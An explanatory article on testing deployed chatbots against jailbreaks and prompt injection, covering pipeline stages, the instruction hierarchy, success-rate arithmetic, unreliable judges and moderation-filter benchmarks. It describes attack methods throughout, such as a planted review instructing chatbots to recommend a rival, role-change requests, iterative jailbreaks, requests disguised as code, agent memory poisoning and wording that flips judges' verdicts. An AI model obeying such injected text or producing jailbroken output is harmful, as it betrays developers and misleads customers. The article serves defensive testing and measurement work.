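# Jailbreak and prompt-injection attacks on deployed chatbots: testing the whole pipeline and documenting the results

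## What a deployed chatbot consists of and where it can be attacked

A modern chatbot is a program built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that takes in text and produces a reply piece by piece. Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the models and sell access to them through an application programming interface (API). Other businesses, the developers, use the API to build applications such as a shop's customer-service assistant, a maths tutor or a program that sorts email. Providers forbid certain outputs, such as instructions for making weapons. Developers add their own rules, which might allow a shop's assistant to discuss only the shop's goods.

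A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce what its provider forbids. A prompt injection is text that overrides the developer's instructions, and it can come from the user or from a web page, document or product review that the chatbot takes in. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) explains that the name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Prompt injection and SQL injection exploit a similar weakness, which is that instructions and data travel through the same channel.

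A deployed chatbot is a pipeline that runs from the user's message to the displayed answer and includes the model and the programs around it. An attack on the product has to get past those programs as well as the model.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a customer asks an online camping shop's chatbot whether a certain steel bottle will keep tea hot overnight.

The developer writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. In this example, the developer tells the model that it is a sales assistant, that it should keep to the shop's products and that it may not offer free shipping. Customers normally cannot see this text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, notes that users may not know such messages exist, and that developers may not know about messages that OpenAI adds.

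In the next step, retrieval, a search program compares the question with a store of text fragments and adds the closest matches to the model's input. This method is known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The developer chooses which pages go into the store but does not write everything on them. If the product pages carry customer reviews, anyone who can post a review can put text into the store. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) found that the web scrapers it tested mostly strip out the layout and keep all the visible text, so the boundary between the shop's description and a stranger's comment can disappear. The search matches fragments by similarity of content, regardless of who wrote them. For the tea question, it returns the bottle's specifications and two reviews, one of them about a leaking lid.

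An input filter is a classifier outside the model that labels a message harmful or harmless so that the application can block or change it. The provider or the developer may run it. Which text it receives depends on its place in the pipeline. A filter that checks only the customer's typed message never receives the reviews. Some filters judge each message by itself, and *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that exploit this by spreading a request over several turns. A general-purpose filter also isn't built around the shop's own rules, and a demand for free shipping contains nothing harmful, so the tea question passes.

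The generator, which is the language model, then receives the system prompt, the earlier conversation, the question and the retrieved fragments. The provider controls the model's training, and the developer chooses which model to use. The model can do little to check the text it receives. According to the *Model Spec*, the assistant also cannot determine whether there is an end user distinct from the developer, or how its messages relate to what that user sees on the screen.

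To learn whether the bottle is in stock, the model can call a tool, which is an outside program. The model writes a request, the application runs the program, and the result returns as a new message, after which the model continues. The stock program receives only the product number, not the conversation. Developers decide which tools to connect, but other companies may operate them, and a web search returns whatever people have written on the pages it finds. Some tool calls, such as sending an email, are hard to undo, and an attack that works through one of them can do its damage before there is any answer for a later stage to inspect.

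The output filter checks the draft answer for harmful content. The provider or the developer controls this filter too, and its categories are also general. They don't cover a false product claim, such as a promise that the bottle keeps tea hot for twelve hours when it does so for only six. The shop's page then displays the answer and turns web addresses into links that the customer can click. The customer sees a sentence about heat and another about the lid, but not which fragments the model used or what results the filters returned.

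Developers can arrange these parts differently. Some put a filter after retrieval so that it also checks the retrieved fragments, and many small chatbots have no separate filter.

### Three kinds of attack, by the parties involved

Kaya and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak involves two parties, an untrusted user and the provider whose safeguards the user attacks. A prompt injection also involves the developer. In a direct injection, the user attacks the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the hostile text comes from an outside source, and the user may be innocent.

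Researchers use these terms more loosely. Rossi and colleagues classed jailbreaks as direct injections and noted that people on online forums had come to use the two terms as synonyms. Defining the terms by the parties involved is more useful for testing, because the tester can then identify whose rule the attacker broke and therefore which defence should have held.

The shop's chatbot can pass one such test and fail the next. Suppose a customer tries to get weapon instructions out of it. The attempt fails because the provider trained the model to refuse such requests and both filters look for this kind of content. The same customer then claims that the chatbot has a new job and asks it for computer code. Code is harmless, and the provider's models routinely write it for other users, so only the system prompt can prevent the chatbot from complying. If the developer wrote nothing stricter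 than a request to be friendly, the customer gets free programming help and the shop pays for it.

Suppose an outsider posts a review of the steel bottle that includes a sentence telling chatbots to recommend a rival shop. The next person to ask about tea is asking an ordinary question, so it passes the input filter. If the model follows the instruction in the review, it produces a polite product recommendation, which the output filter has no reason to block. Neither refusing to give weapon instructions nor strictly forbidding coding would prevent this attack.

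A chatbot without retrieval or tools gives an outside author no way to inject instructions, but a simple jailbreak may still work on it if its model is poorly trained. A defence that works against one attack also may not work against another of the same class. In 2025 experiments by Kaya and colleagues, a system prompt that explicitly forbade coding stopped attackers from using the chatbot to code when they could send only ordinary user messages, but strict prompts did little against direct injections aimed at a tool.

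### Message roles and the instruction hierarchy

Everything reaches the model as one sequence of text, so applications use message roles (labels such as system, user, assistant and tool) to mark where the shop's instructions end and the customer's words begin. For some time, these labels did little to settle conflicts between instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full administrative rights. It proposed training models to give the developer's system message the highest priority, followed by the user's message, then text from tools and web pages.

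A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the developer's purpose. Wallace and colleagues call such instructions aligned. For example, if a customer asks a sales assistant to answer in Spanish, the model should comply. If the customer tells it to become a gardening helper, the instruction is misaligned, and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

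To create training examples with aligned instructions, the researchers split a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different ranks. They then trained the model to give the answer that the whole request would have produced. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never received the lower-ranked text. They treated every instruction found in web results as misaligned. A second model, rewarded whenever its inserted text confused the target, generated the injections for the web-result examples.

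They applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, and robustness against jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests. These are a company's own measurements on a model that is now long out of date, but Kaya and colleagues describe the hierarchy as a central defence that commercial models have adopted.

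Describing the instruction hierarchy in the prompt is a poor substitute for training a model to follow it. *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of how well models follow the hierarchy, added a paragraph to the prompt stating the order of priority and found no noticeable improvement. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, averaged under 20 points both with and without the paragraph.

OpenAI has since added more levels to its version. In the *Model Spec*, root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System messages rank next, followed by developer messages, user messages, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. The shop's system prompt is sent as a developer message in this scheme, since OpenAI reserves the system role for itself. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them some. OpenAI's *Model Release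 Notes* date the separate root level to September 2025, and their summary of an August 2026 revision mentions no change to the order.

One example in the *Model Spec* resembles the camping shop case. A developer forbids free shipping, then pastes in a customer's saved preferences as quoted text and tells the assistant to use them for style only. The preferences include requests for a thank-you phrase at the end of each reply and for any shipping discount the customer wants. The assistant should include the thank-you phrase but decline to offer free shipping. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

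Even a perfectly trained model would depend on the application to assign roles correctly. Kaya and colleagues found website plugins that put retrieved text under the system role, which gives a stranger's review the same rank as the shop's own instructions. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that training fixes a small set of role labels. Even when the application assigns roles correctly, the shop's product description and the review beneath it may well share one tool label, which does not rank one above the other.

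A deeper difficulty is that no message is inherently an instruction or data. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that an assistant fetches while its system prompt prohibits sharing project details outside the organisation. The email may be only information in one conversation, while in another the same words imply a directive to share the details, which conflicts with the rule. The model has to determine which case it is in before it can apply any ranking, and an indirect injection succeeds when the model gets this wrong and lets the outside text compete with a higher-ranked rule.

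### What a tester can attack

The cheapest target for a researcher to test is the bare model, reached through its API. The researcher writes every message and can repeat a trial as often as the budget allows. This test leaves out the shop's system prompt, documents and tools, and any filter around the model. According to Xin and colleagues, earlier evaluations of jailbreaks tested models alone and may therefore have overestimated how well the attacks work in practice. Even a model reached through the API may not be completely bare, because OpenAI can add system messages that its API customers never learn about.

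To restore the missing parts, a researcher can build a replica by copying product pages, writing a plausible system prompt, and connecting retrieval and filters, then attack it on a private machine, as Kaya and colleagues did with 35 pages from a maker of water bottles. In a replica, a tester can plant a hostile review without exposing real customers to it, and can switch off one stage at a time to find out which one stopped an attack. A replica lacks whatever the researcher could not learn about the original. Kaya and colleagues left out the tools that individual developers had built, because finding out how they worked would have required invasive probing. A replica also lacks the provider's monitoring of live accounts, which OpenAI says it uses to detect violations of its policies.

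Only the live product contains every stage as customers encounter it, but a tester can do little more there than send messages and read the replies. A refusal could have come from the input filter, the model or the output filter. The system also changes without notice. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, and in October it reported that ChatGPT was passing sensitive parts of conversations to a different kind of model. A test repeated a month later may therefore be testing a different system. Because real customers use the product, a tester also cannot responsibly plant a review containing hostile instructions to see how the chatbot responds.

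Results from one target are therefore only a limited guide to another. The shop's filters may catch a jailbreak that works on the bare model, and the shop may still be exposed through a review or a tool that the bare model never had, even if every attack on the bare model fails.

Research moved only slowly from models to whole systems. Rossi and colleagues report that Preamble, an AI safety company, privately notified OpenAI of prompt injection in GPT-3 in May 2022, though others also claim the discovery. Riley Goodside made the attack widely known by demonstrating it on Twitter in September 2022. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's new Bing Chat got it to reveal its confidential instructions and its internal name, Sydney. Other demonstrations that year showed that text invisible to a human reader could steer a chatbot that processed the page. Much of the evidence from this period consists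 of screenshots and forum posts about prompts that the companies soon blocked. Rossi and colleagues searched the academic literature up to September 2023 and found 123 relevant papers, the vast majority of them preprints without peer review. OpenAI's 2024 work on the instruction hierarchy still focused on the model. Xin and colleagues presented their 2025 experiments as the first systematic evaluation of jailbreaks across the input filter, the model and the output filter together.

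## How success is counted when an attack must pass several stages

An attack on a deployed chatbot can fail at any stage, so testers need a definition of success that covers them all. Xin and colleagues gave one for their December 2025 experiments. They describe the system as

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

where P is the attacker's prompt, the inner filter is the input filter and the outer one is the output filter. A judge, which may be a person or another model, then compares the final output with a harmful goal that the tester set beforehand. The attack succeeds only if the inner filter does not flag the prompt, the outer filter does not flag the answer and the judge finds that the output meets the goal.

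The experiments used 417 harmful goals and reported four rates, each a share of all the goals.

| Rate | What the tester counts |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Answers that meet the goal according to the judge, with no filters in place |
| Input detection rate | Prompts that the input filter flags |
| Output detection rate | Answers that the output filter flags |
| Pass rate | Cases in which neither filter flags anything |

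None of these metrics measures end-to-end success. The attack success rate doesn't account for the filters. The pass rate doesn't account for the judge's verdict, so a prompt that gets past the input filter but produces a useless answer still raises it, because the output filter has nothing to flag. This happened when Xin and colleagues tried DeepInception, a published jailbreak, on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The attack success rate was 0.00, so the attacker gained nothing or almost nothing, but the pass rate was 0.27 with OpenAI's moderation filter and 0.85 with GradSafe, a filter that checks only prompts.

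End-to-end success requires both a pass and a harmful answer, so its rate can't be higher than the smaller of the pass rate and the attack success rate. It also can't be lower than their sum minus one. PAIR, another jailbreak, had an attack success rate of 0.68 on the same model and a pass rate of 0.38 with OpenAI's filter. Its end-to-end success rate was therefore between 0.06 and 0.38, and the published totals don't narrow that range. A tester who records the result of every stage for each attempt can count the attempts that succeeded at every stage.

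### Multiplying the stages

The formula leaves out retrieval, which matters for an attack through a planted text. The planted review of the camping shop's steel bottle, for example, tells chatbots to recommend a rival. Suppose the shop runs its input filter on the retrieved fragments, and its output filter looks for competitors' names.

Customers ask 1,000 questions about the bottle. The search returns the planted review for 600 of them (60%). The input filter lets the review through in half of those cases, which leaves 300. The model follows the review's instruction in 120 of the 300 (40%), and the output filter misses 36 of the 120 (30%). The attack therefore succeeds end to end on 36 of the 1,000 questions, or 3.6% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3).

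The multiplication is correct only because each percentage is calculated from the cases that survived the previous stage. The output filter passes 916 of the 1,000 answers, or about 92%, because most of them are ordinary remarks about tea. A tester who used 92% instead of the 30% would report 11% end-to-end success, three times the true rate.

It is easy to make a similar mistake with the rates from Xin and colleagues, because they calculated output detection over all prompts, including those that the input filter would have stopped. In the PAIR test, OpenAI's filter flagged 61% of the prompts and 32% of the answers. If the two checks failed independently, 0.39 × 0.68, or about 27%, would pass both. The reported pass rate was 38%, barely below the 39% that passed the input check, so the output check added almost nothing. Filters that share a model or training data may well miss the same cases.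 Individual figures in these tables need some caution, however. For PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo, the paper gives a pass rate of 50%, but the input filter flagged 57% of the prompts, so by the paper's own definition at most 43% could have passed.

Testers can also measure a late stage directly by forcing the earlier ones to succeed. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of the AI agent OpenClaw, did this for attacks that first plant text in the agent's stored files and later trigger a harmful action. The study measured two rates. The first is the share of attempts in which the agent accepts the planted text, which the researchers checked by comparing the files before and after. The second is the share in which the agent carries out the action once the text is there. Where the first stage was unreliable, the researchers put the text into the files themselves before the session began, so that every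 trial reached the second stage. This method produces enough cases to measure a stage that few attacks would otherwise reach, but it assumes that the agent treats text placed by the experimenter like text it stored itself during an attack.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 3.6% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is 0.964 to the power n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 52% after 20 attempts and 97% after 100. With the planted review, the attacker does not need to retry, because every customer who asks about the bottle starts a new attempt.

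Independence is a strong assumption. A search program usually returns the same fragments for the same question, so if a question did not bring up the review, repeating it is unlikely to help. Suppose the 60% retrieval rate means that the search always finds the review for some questions and never for the others. For a question picked at random, the chance of success is 43% after 20 attempts and can never exceed 60%. If the filters and the model also behaved identically each time, the chance would stay at 3.6% however often anyone asked.

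Providers can also cut the series of attempts short. An attacker who loses the account after five attempts has had about a 17% chance of success, compared with 97% over 100 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) left commercial models out of its experiments partly because submitting harmful requests often led to account suspensions. A limit of 20 messages a day would spread 100 attempts over five days, and the provider may change the system in that time. These measures are less effective against an indirect injection, because the messages come from innocent customers with their own accounts.

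Dependence can also favour the attacker, who may learn from each failure. In *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), an audit of coding agents, the testing program passed evidence from each failed attempt to the next, which used a revised scheme, and stopped at the first success. The share of cases broken this way depends on how many revisions the tester allows and cannot be calculated from the first attempt's success rate.

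A success rate after one attempt and a success rate after 100 measure different things, even if papers use the same name for both. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on rates that are not comparable. A report should at least give the number of attempts allowed for each goal, the success rate per attempt and the share of goals reached after all attempts.

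### When the judge is wrong

All these calculations assume that the tester knows which attempts succeeded. When real successes are rare, a judge that miscounts even a small share of the failures can report more false successes than real ones. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of the real successes and wrongly counts 5% of the failures as successes. In 1,000 attempts with 36 real successes, it finds about 32 of them and adds about 48 failures. The tester then reports a success rate of about 8%, more than twice the true rate of 3.6%, and about three in five of the counted successes are false.

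Retries make the problem worse. A tester may allow 20 attempts per goal and count the goal as reached if the judge flags any one answer. If the judge's errors are independent, the same 5% error rate would make the attack appear to succeed on 64% of goals, even if the chatbot never gave a harmful answer. One attack that Schwinn and colleagues studied makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. They concluded that it exploited the judges' false alarms more than weaknesses in the models.

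Researchers have never agreed on one way to judge whether an attack succeeded. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 papers released between May 2023 and April 2024. Some of the papers relied on human readers, and others searched the answers for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". The rest prompted a chat model to grade the answers or used a trained classifier.

The choice can change the result completely. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five attacks with 200 harmful requests on four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 2. It compared the success counts of automatic judges with those from a majority vote of five graduate students. The following figures average the published rates over the 20 combinations of attack and model.

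| Judge | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Graduate students | 11% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 70% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta | 39% |
| GPT-4 with a grading prompt | 39% |
| HarmBench, a classifier trained to recognise harmful behaviour | 36% |
| StrongREJECT, a scoring rubric for a chat model | 21% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 2% |

The search for refusal phrases counts every answer that lacks one as a success, including nonsense. The moderation service looks for harmful language, so it may miss a dangerous answer written in neutral prose. GPT-4 overstated success by about 27 percentage points. Xin and colleagues also used GPT-4 as their judge, so their attack success rates may be too high, although a different grading prompt could change the size of the error. For one attack, Liu and colleagues report identical figures on two models for six of their seven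 automatic judges, which looks like a copying error. The gaps in the table are far too large for such an error to explain.

Other studies found judges that err in the opposite direction. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges with human verdicts on 596 answers, measuring precision (the share of counted successes that were real) and recall (the share of real successes that were counted). The HarmBench classifier had a recall of 97% and a precision of 84%, so it counted too many successes. Three small chat models had precisions of 81% to 94% but recalls of only 6% to 65%, so they would make an attack look much weaker than it was. Together with the GPT-4 result, this means a tester cannot assume that a chat-model judge will err in a particular direction.

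Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can hide both problems. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 330 answers in which GPT-4o mini had not openly refused, and human labellers counted 73 of them, or 22%, as successful jailbreaks. A judge that labelled every answer a failure would be 78% accurate. One published method, built on Llama Guard, had that accuracy and found no successes. The criteria of JailbreakRadar, a jailbreak benchmark, had a recall of 99% and a precision of 24%, while StrongREJECT had a recall of 26% and a precision of 69%. JailbreakRadar would therefore give a success rate of about 92%, and StrongREJECT about 8%.

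Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, then tested six judges on those 330 answers and on another 400. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best. It agreed with the human labels on 95.2% of the first set and 92.3% of the second, and it wrongly counted 3.9% and 5.8% of the failures as successes. StrongREJECT came second on the 330 answers with 93.0% accuracy, although it had missed three quarters of the successes in the earlier test. Huang and colleagues had reported 97.3% for their own method, JailMeter, but it finished behind both in Mu's test. The earlier study ran the scoring procedures on GPT-4o mini, while Mu used a version of Qwen modified not to refuse. For others to reproduce a result, a report must therefore name both the judging method and the model that applied it.

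Attacks can also produce answers unlike the ones developers used to check their judges. Schwinn and colleagues ran five attacks on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT's trained scoring model had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed in only 1,437 cases, about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also reports that labels became rarer as harmfulness increased, which fits the counts.) On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample is unusually hard because one judge had already flagged every answer in it. It provides strong evidence of false alarms but none about the successes that the first judge missed.

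Human labels also vary in their standard. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work in practice. Liu and colleagues required detailed and correct guidance. Fluent but useless instructions count as a success only under the first rule, so some disagreements between judges come from different definitions of success.

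Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision and publishing this corrected rate beside the raw one. This works only if successes are about as common in the new test as in the sample used to check the judge. About 45% of Gao's 596 answers were harmful, and the figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If the true success rate were 3.6%, the same classifier would report about 19%, and multiplying by its precision of 0.835 would only lower that to 16%.

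A better correction uses the judge's two error rates separately:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Here the false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes. In the earlier example, (8.06 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) recovers the true success rate of 3.6%. When successes are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change the result substantially. If that rate were really 6%, the same reported figure would imply a true success rate of only about 2.5%. With 1,000 attempts and about 80 flagged answers, it is safer for people to read all the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest.

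A judge can also be manipulated. When Gao added harmless wording around harmful answers that the judges had correctly flagged, the three chat models reversed their verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases. HarmBench reversed its verdict in only 3.4% of cases, but an attack that used its published parameters changed 21 of 30 verdicts. Some of these tests used few answers, and all the data came from one source.

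### Whether a counted success is useful

A jailbreak that is correctly counted as a success may still be of little help to an attacker if it makes the model's answers worse. Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured this loss at Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, and compared each model's accuracy with and without the jailbreak.

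More capable models lost less accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost 33.1% of its usual accuracy on average, a drop of 20.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier work on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had found losses above 90% for some attacks. A discount based on those older models would seriously understate what an attacker could get from a newer one.

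Performance fell more on questions that required reasoning than on questions of recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the test that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the one that depended least. In a preliminary trial on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusal training lost 40% on average. An attacker may therefore lose almost no performance when seeking a single fact, but may still lose a good deal on a long piece of work.

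For each jailbreak and test, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, so the results describe a persistent attacker with time to experiment. They are not end-to-end success rates, because most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current filters. But the jailbreak that best evaded those filters reduced the strongest configuration's accuracy by only about 2%, so testers cannot assume that an attack that passes the filters will spoil the answer. All the models came from one company, and the researchers assumed that accuracy losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

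The usefulness of an injection depends less on the quality of an explanation than on whether the attacker gets the intended outcome. The outsider who planted the review wants the customer to see the rival's name, and someone stealing data wants it to arrive at an address they control. *Blocking at the Boundary* sets such a target before each attack. Its judge counts a success only if the evidence shows that the agent encountered the injected text and that the text caused the target outcome. A run that merely differs from a normal one does not qualify. Human reviewers still removed 14 cases for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and 15 for OpenAI's, Codex, because the judge's positive verdicts did not hold up. In the shop, the chatbot might recommend a rival because the bottle is out of stock, so a tester should ask the same question without the planted review and also check that the search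 returned the review in the attacked run.

### What a live test must record

On a live product, the tester sees only the replies, and the system may change before anyone can repeat the test. Each test record should therefore contain the following.

- The product and how the tester reached it, whether through the website, a phone app or the API. The same model may have different filters in each.
- The version that the provider displays, if any, and the date and time of every attempt. The displayed name may identify the model but not the filters around it.
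- The type of account (free, paid or business), and any earlier warnings or restrictions on it.
- The settings, including memory, web search, connected tools and any custom instructions, and whether each attempt began in a new conversation.
- The number of attempts, including those that failed or ended in a technical error, and the rule for when to stop.
- The apparent stage of each refusal, with the evidence for it.
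- The judge, the standard it applied and, for an automatic judge, the model and prompt.

A report that an attack failed means little without the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and the true success rate is 3.6%, a tester has a 48% chance of seeing 20 failures in a row. At the usual 95% confidence level, 20 failures and no successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and 100 failures and no successes with a rate of up to about 3%.

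The reason for each failure also matters, because an attack can fail through an error rather than a defence. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested injections found on public web pages and reported effective injections, errors and detections separately. In 800 trials on closed commercial models, 0.6% of the injections took effect, 3.9% of the trials ended in errors and the models detected the injection in 25.1%. In 1,200 trials on small models, 4.2% of the injections took effect, 16.2% of the trials ended in errors and the models detected the injection in 4.8%. Some attacks on the small models may therefore have failed because the models performed poorly, and a more reliable model without better defences might be easier to attack.

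On a live chatbot, the tester usually has to infer from the reply which stage blocked the attack. A fixed notice that appears at once suggests an input filter, and an answer that begins and then disappears suggests an output filter. A refusal that discusses the request in detail probably comes from the model. These signs can mislead, since a provider can make a filter's notice read like the model's own words. The tester should save the exact reply and its timing, and record the inferred stage separately, or "unknown" if the signs are inconclusive.

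## Laboratory tests of moderation filters around a model

A test of a filter needs harmless messages as well as harmful ones, because a filter that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Xin and colleagues took harmful prompts from five existing test sets, removed those that overlapped in meaning and kept 417, which cover ten kinds of content that OpenAI's usage policy forbids. They matched each one with a harmless prompt on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for bomb-making instructions with a question about how bomb technology has evolved over the past few decades.

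The researchers ran the harmful prompts through ten published jailbreaks. Some search automatically for wording that works, some use a second language model to rewrite the request, and others hide the request in a story or a piece of code. One, Crescendo, works towards its goal over several turns. The targets were five small open models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Not every attack ran on every model, so the results cover 61 combinations of attack and model.

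Each combination faced six filters, one at a time:

- OpenAI's moderation service.
- Llama Guard, which is itself a language model.
- PromptGuard, a much smaller Meta classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections.
- InjecGuard, a classifier for injections whose developers tried to reduce false alarms.
- GradSafe, the prompt-only filter, which measures how a prompt paired with a willing reply would change a model's parameters in training.
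- o3, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers simply asked it whether a text described harmful behaviour.

The exact versions of two filters are uncertain. The paper describes Llama Guard as built on Llama 2 but links to the third version of Llama Guard, and it labels the prompt for o3 with the name of an older model, o1.

### One attack against six filters

TAP is a jailbreak in which one language model writes many versions of a request and another discards those that seem unlikely to work. Against Mistral 7B without a filter, it succeeded for 98% of the goals. The table shows how each filter handled the same attack. The last column gives the false positive rate on the harmless counterparts, which the researchers submitted without a jailbreak.

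| Filter | Prompts flagged | Answers flagged | Pass rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 71% | 34% | 28% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 87% | 69% | 8% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 20% | 2% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 27% | 33% | 55% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 89% | not applicable | 11% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 95% | 1% | 14% |

TAP succeeded almost every time, so the pass rate here is close to the end-to-end success rate. End-to-end success was between 6% and 8% with Llama Guard and between 53% and 55% with InjecGuard.

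The ranking of the filters changes with the attack. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside an ordinary-looking task. In Xin and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B, the share of ReNeLLM attempts that got past the input check and succeeded was 53% with OpenAI's filter, 10% with Llama Guard and 2% with o3. GradSafe flagged 3% of the ReNeLLM prompts, so 82% of the attempts got past it and succeeded. These figures come from a chart. The main table gives GradSafe a detection rate of 75% for the same case, but that row seems to contain misplaced numbers. It lists InjecGuard as flagging 97% of the answers while letting 86% of the cases pass, which is impossible.

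### Whether at least one filter catches every attack

Xin and colleagues mainly conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak they tested. PromptGuard flagged at least 94% of the jailbreak prompts in almost every combination, but it also flagged every harmless prompt. Its detections in this test therefore can't be used to tell attacks from harmless prompts.

The way the researchers set up the filter may be at fault. PromptGuard produces separate scores for jailbreaks, injections and harmless text. The researchers added the jailbreak and injection scores and flagged any prompt with a total above 0.99. Meta recommends the filter especially for third-party content, where any instruction is suspicious. Users' messages to a chatbot are normally instructions, so the injection score may have been high for all of them.

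Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, ran the same model with its default settings. It flagged between 53% and 59% of their jailbreak prompts and 0.6% of their 1,000 harmless ones. The harmless prompts were safe, everyday instructions, which must explain some of the difference between 100% and 0.6% but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Without PromptGuard, the conclusion still holds, but it depends on o3. At most 9% of the cases passed o3 in any of the 61 combinations, and it flagged 14% of the harmless prompts. Llama Guard flagged fewer than half as many harmless prompts but let more attacks through. Its median pass rate was 12%, and its highest was 48%, for the PAIR jailbreak on GPT-4o. The highest pass rate for OpenAI's filter was 81%. A developer has to choose a filter before the attack arrives, so the worst result of the installed filter is more useful than the best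 of six results.

A high pass rate can also come from an attack that fails, as with DeepInception. Xin and colleagues found higher pass rates on the two Llama models and suggested that successful jailbreaks of these models are harder to spot. A simpler explanation is that the Llama models refused more often, and refusals contain nothing harmful for an output filter to flag. PAIR succeeded on 25% of the goals against Llama 2, and Llama Guard flagged 6% of the answers. Against Mistral, PAIR succeeded on 94% of the goals, and Llama Guard flagged 76% of the answers.

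Llama Guard flagged 96% of plain harmful requests. When a jailbreak called CodeChameleon disguised the requests as programming tasks, the filter flagged only 35% to 56% of them, depending on the target model.

Most of these attacks were designed to get past a model, without these filters in mind. In a short trial added to the peer-reviewed version, Xin and colleagues let TAP revise its prompts against OpenAI's filter, and TAP's success rate with the filter in place roughly tripled. The target models are also several generations old. This matters less for an input filter, which checks a prompt before any model answers it, but TAP and PAIR revise their prompts based on the target's replies. Against a newer model, they might need different prompts, which could be easier or harder to detect.

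### A few attacks among many harmless messages

The harmful and harmless prompts in the laboratory are equal in number. On a public chatbot, attacks are probably rare, and this changes what a flag means. Take a million messages that include 1,000 attacks, and give Llama Guard the rates from the plain prompts, 96% detection and 6% false positives. It flags 960 of the attacks and 59,940 of the 999,000 harmless messages. Of its 60,900 flags, only 1.6% are attacks. The general formula is

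share of flags that are attacks = (detection rate × attacks) ÷ (detection rate × attacks + false positive rate × harmless messages)

The next table applies it to four of the filters.

| Filter | Attacks flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 770 | 49,950 | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard | 960 | 59,940 | 1.6% |
| o3 | 990 | 139,860 | 0.7% |
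| PromptGuard | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |

PromptGuard's 0.1% equals the share of attacks among all the messages, so picking messages at random would give the same result. o3's result is less than half of Llama Guard's, although o3 misses only 10 attacks and Llama Guard misses 40.

Even if Llama Guard caught every attack, attacks would still make up only 1.6% of flagged messages. Reducing its false positive rate from 6% to 0.6% would raise that share to about 14%. At the 6% rate, a chatbot that blocks every flagged message leaves about 60,000 harmless messages unanswered. If employees review the flags instead, at one minute each, they need about 1,000 hours.

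These totals are almost certainly too high for ordinary traffic, because the false positive rates come from harmless prompts about dangerous topics. A camping shop's customers, for example, rarely mention bombs when they ask about steel bottles. *JailbreakBench*, one of the sources of the prompts, also supplies pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of content filters, explains that this matching prevents a filter from scoring well by recognising the topic alone.

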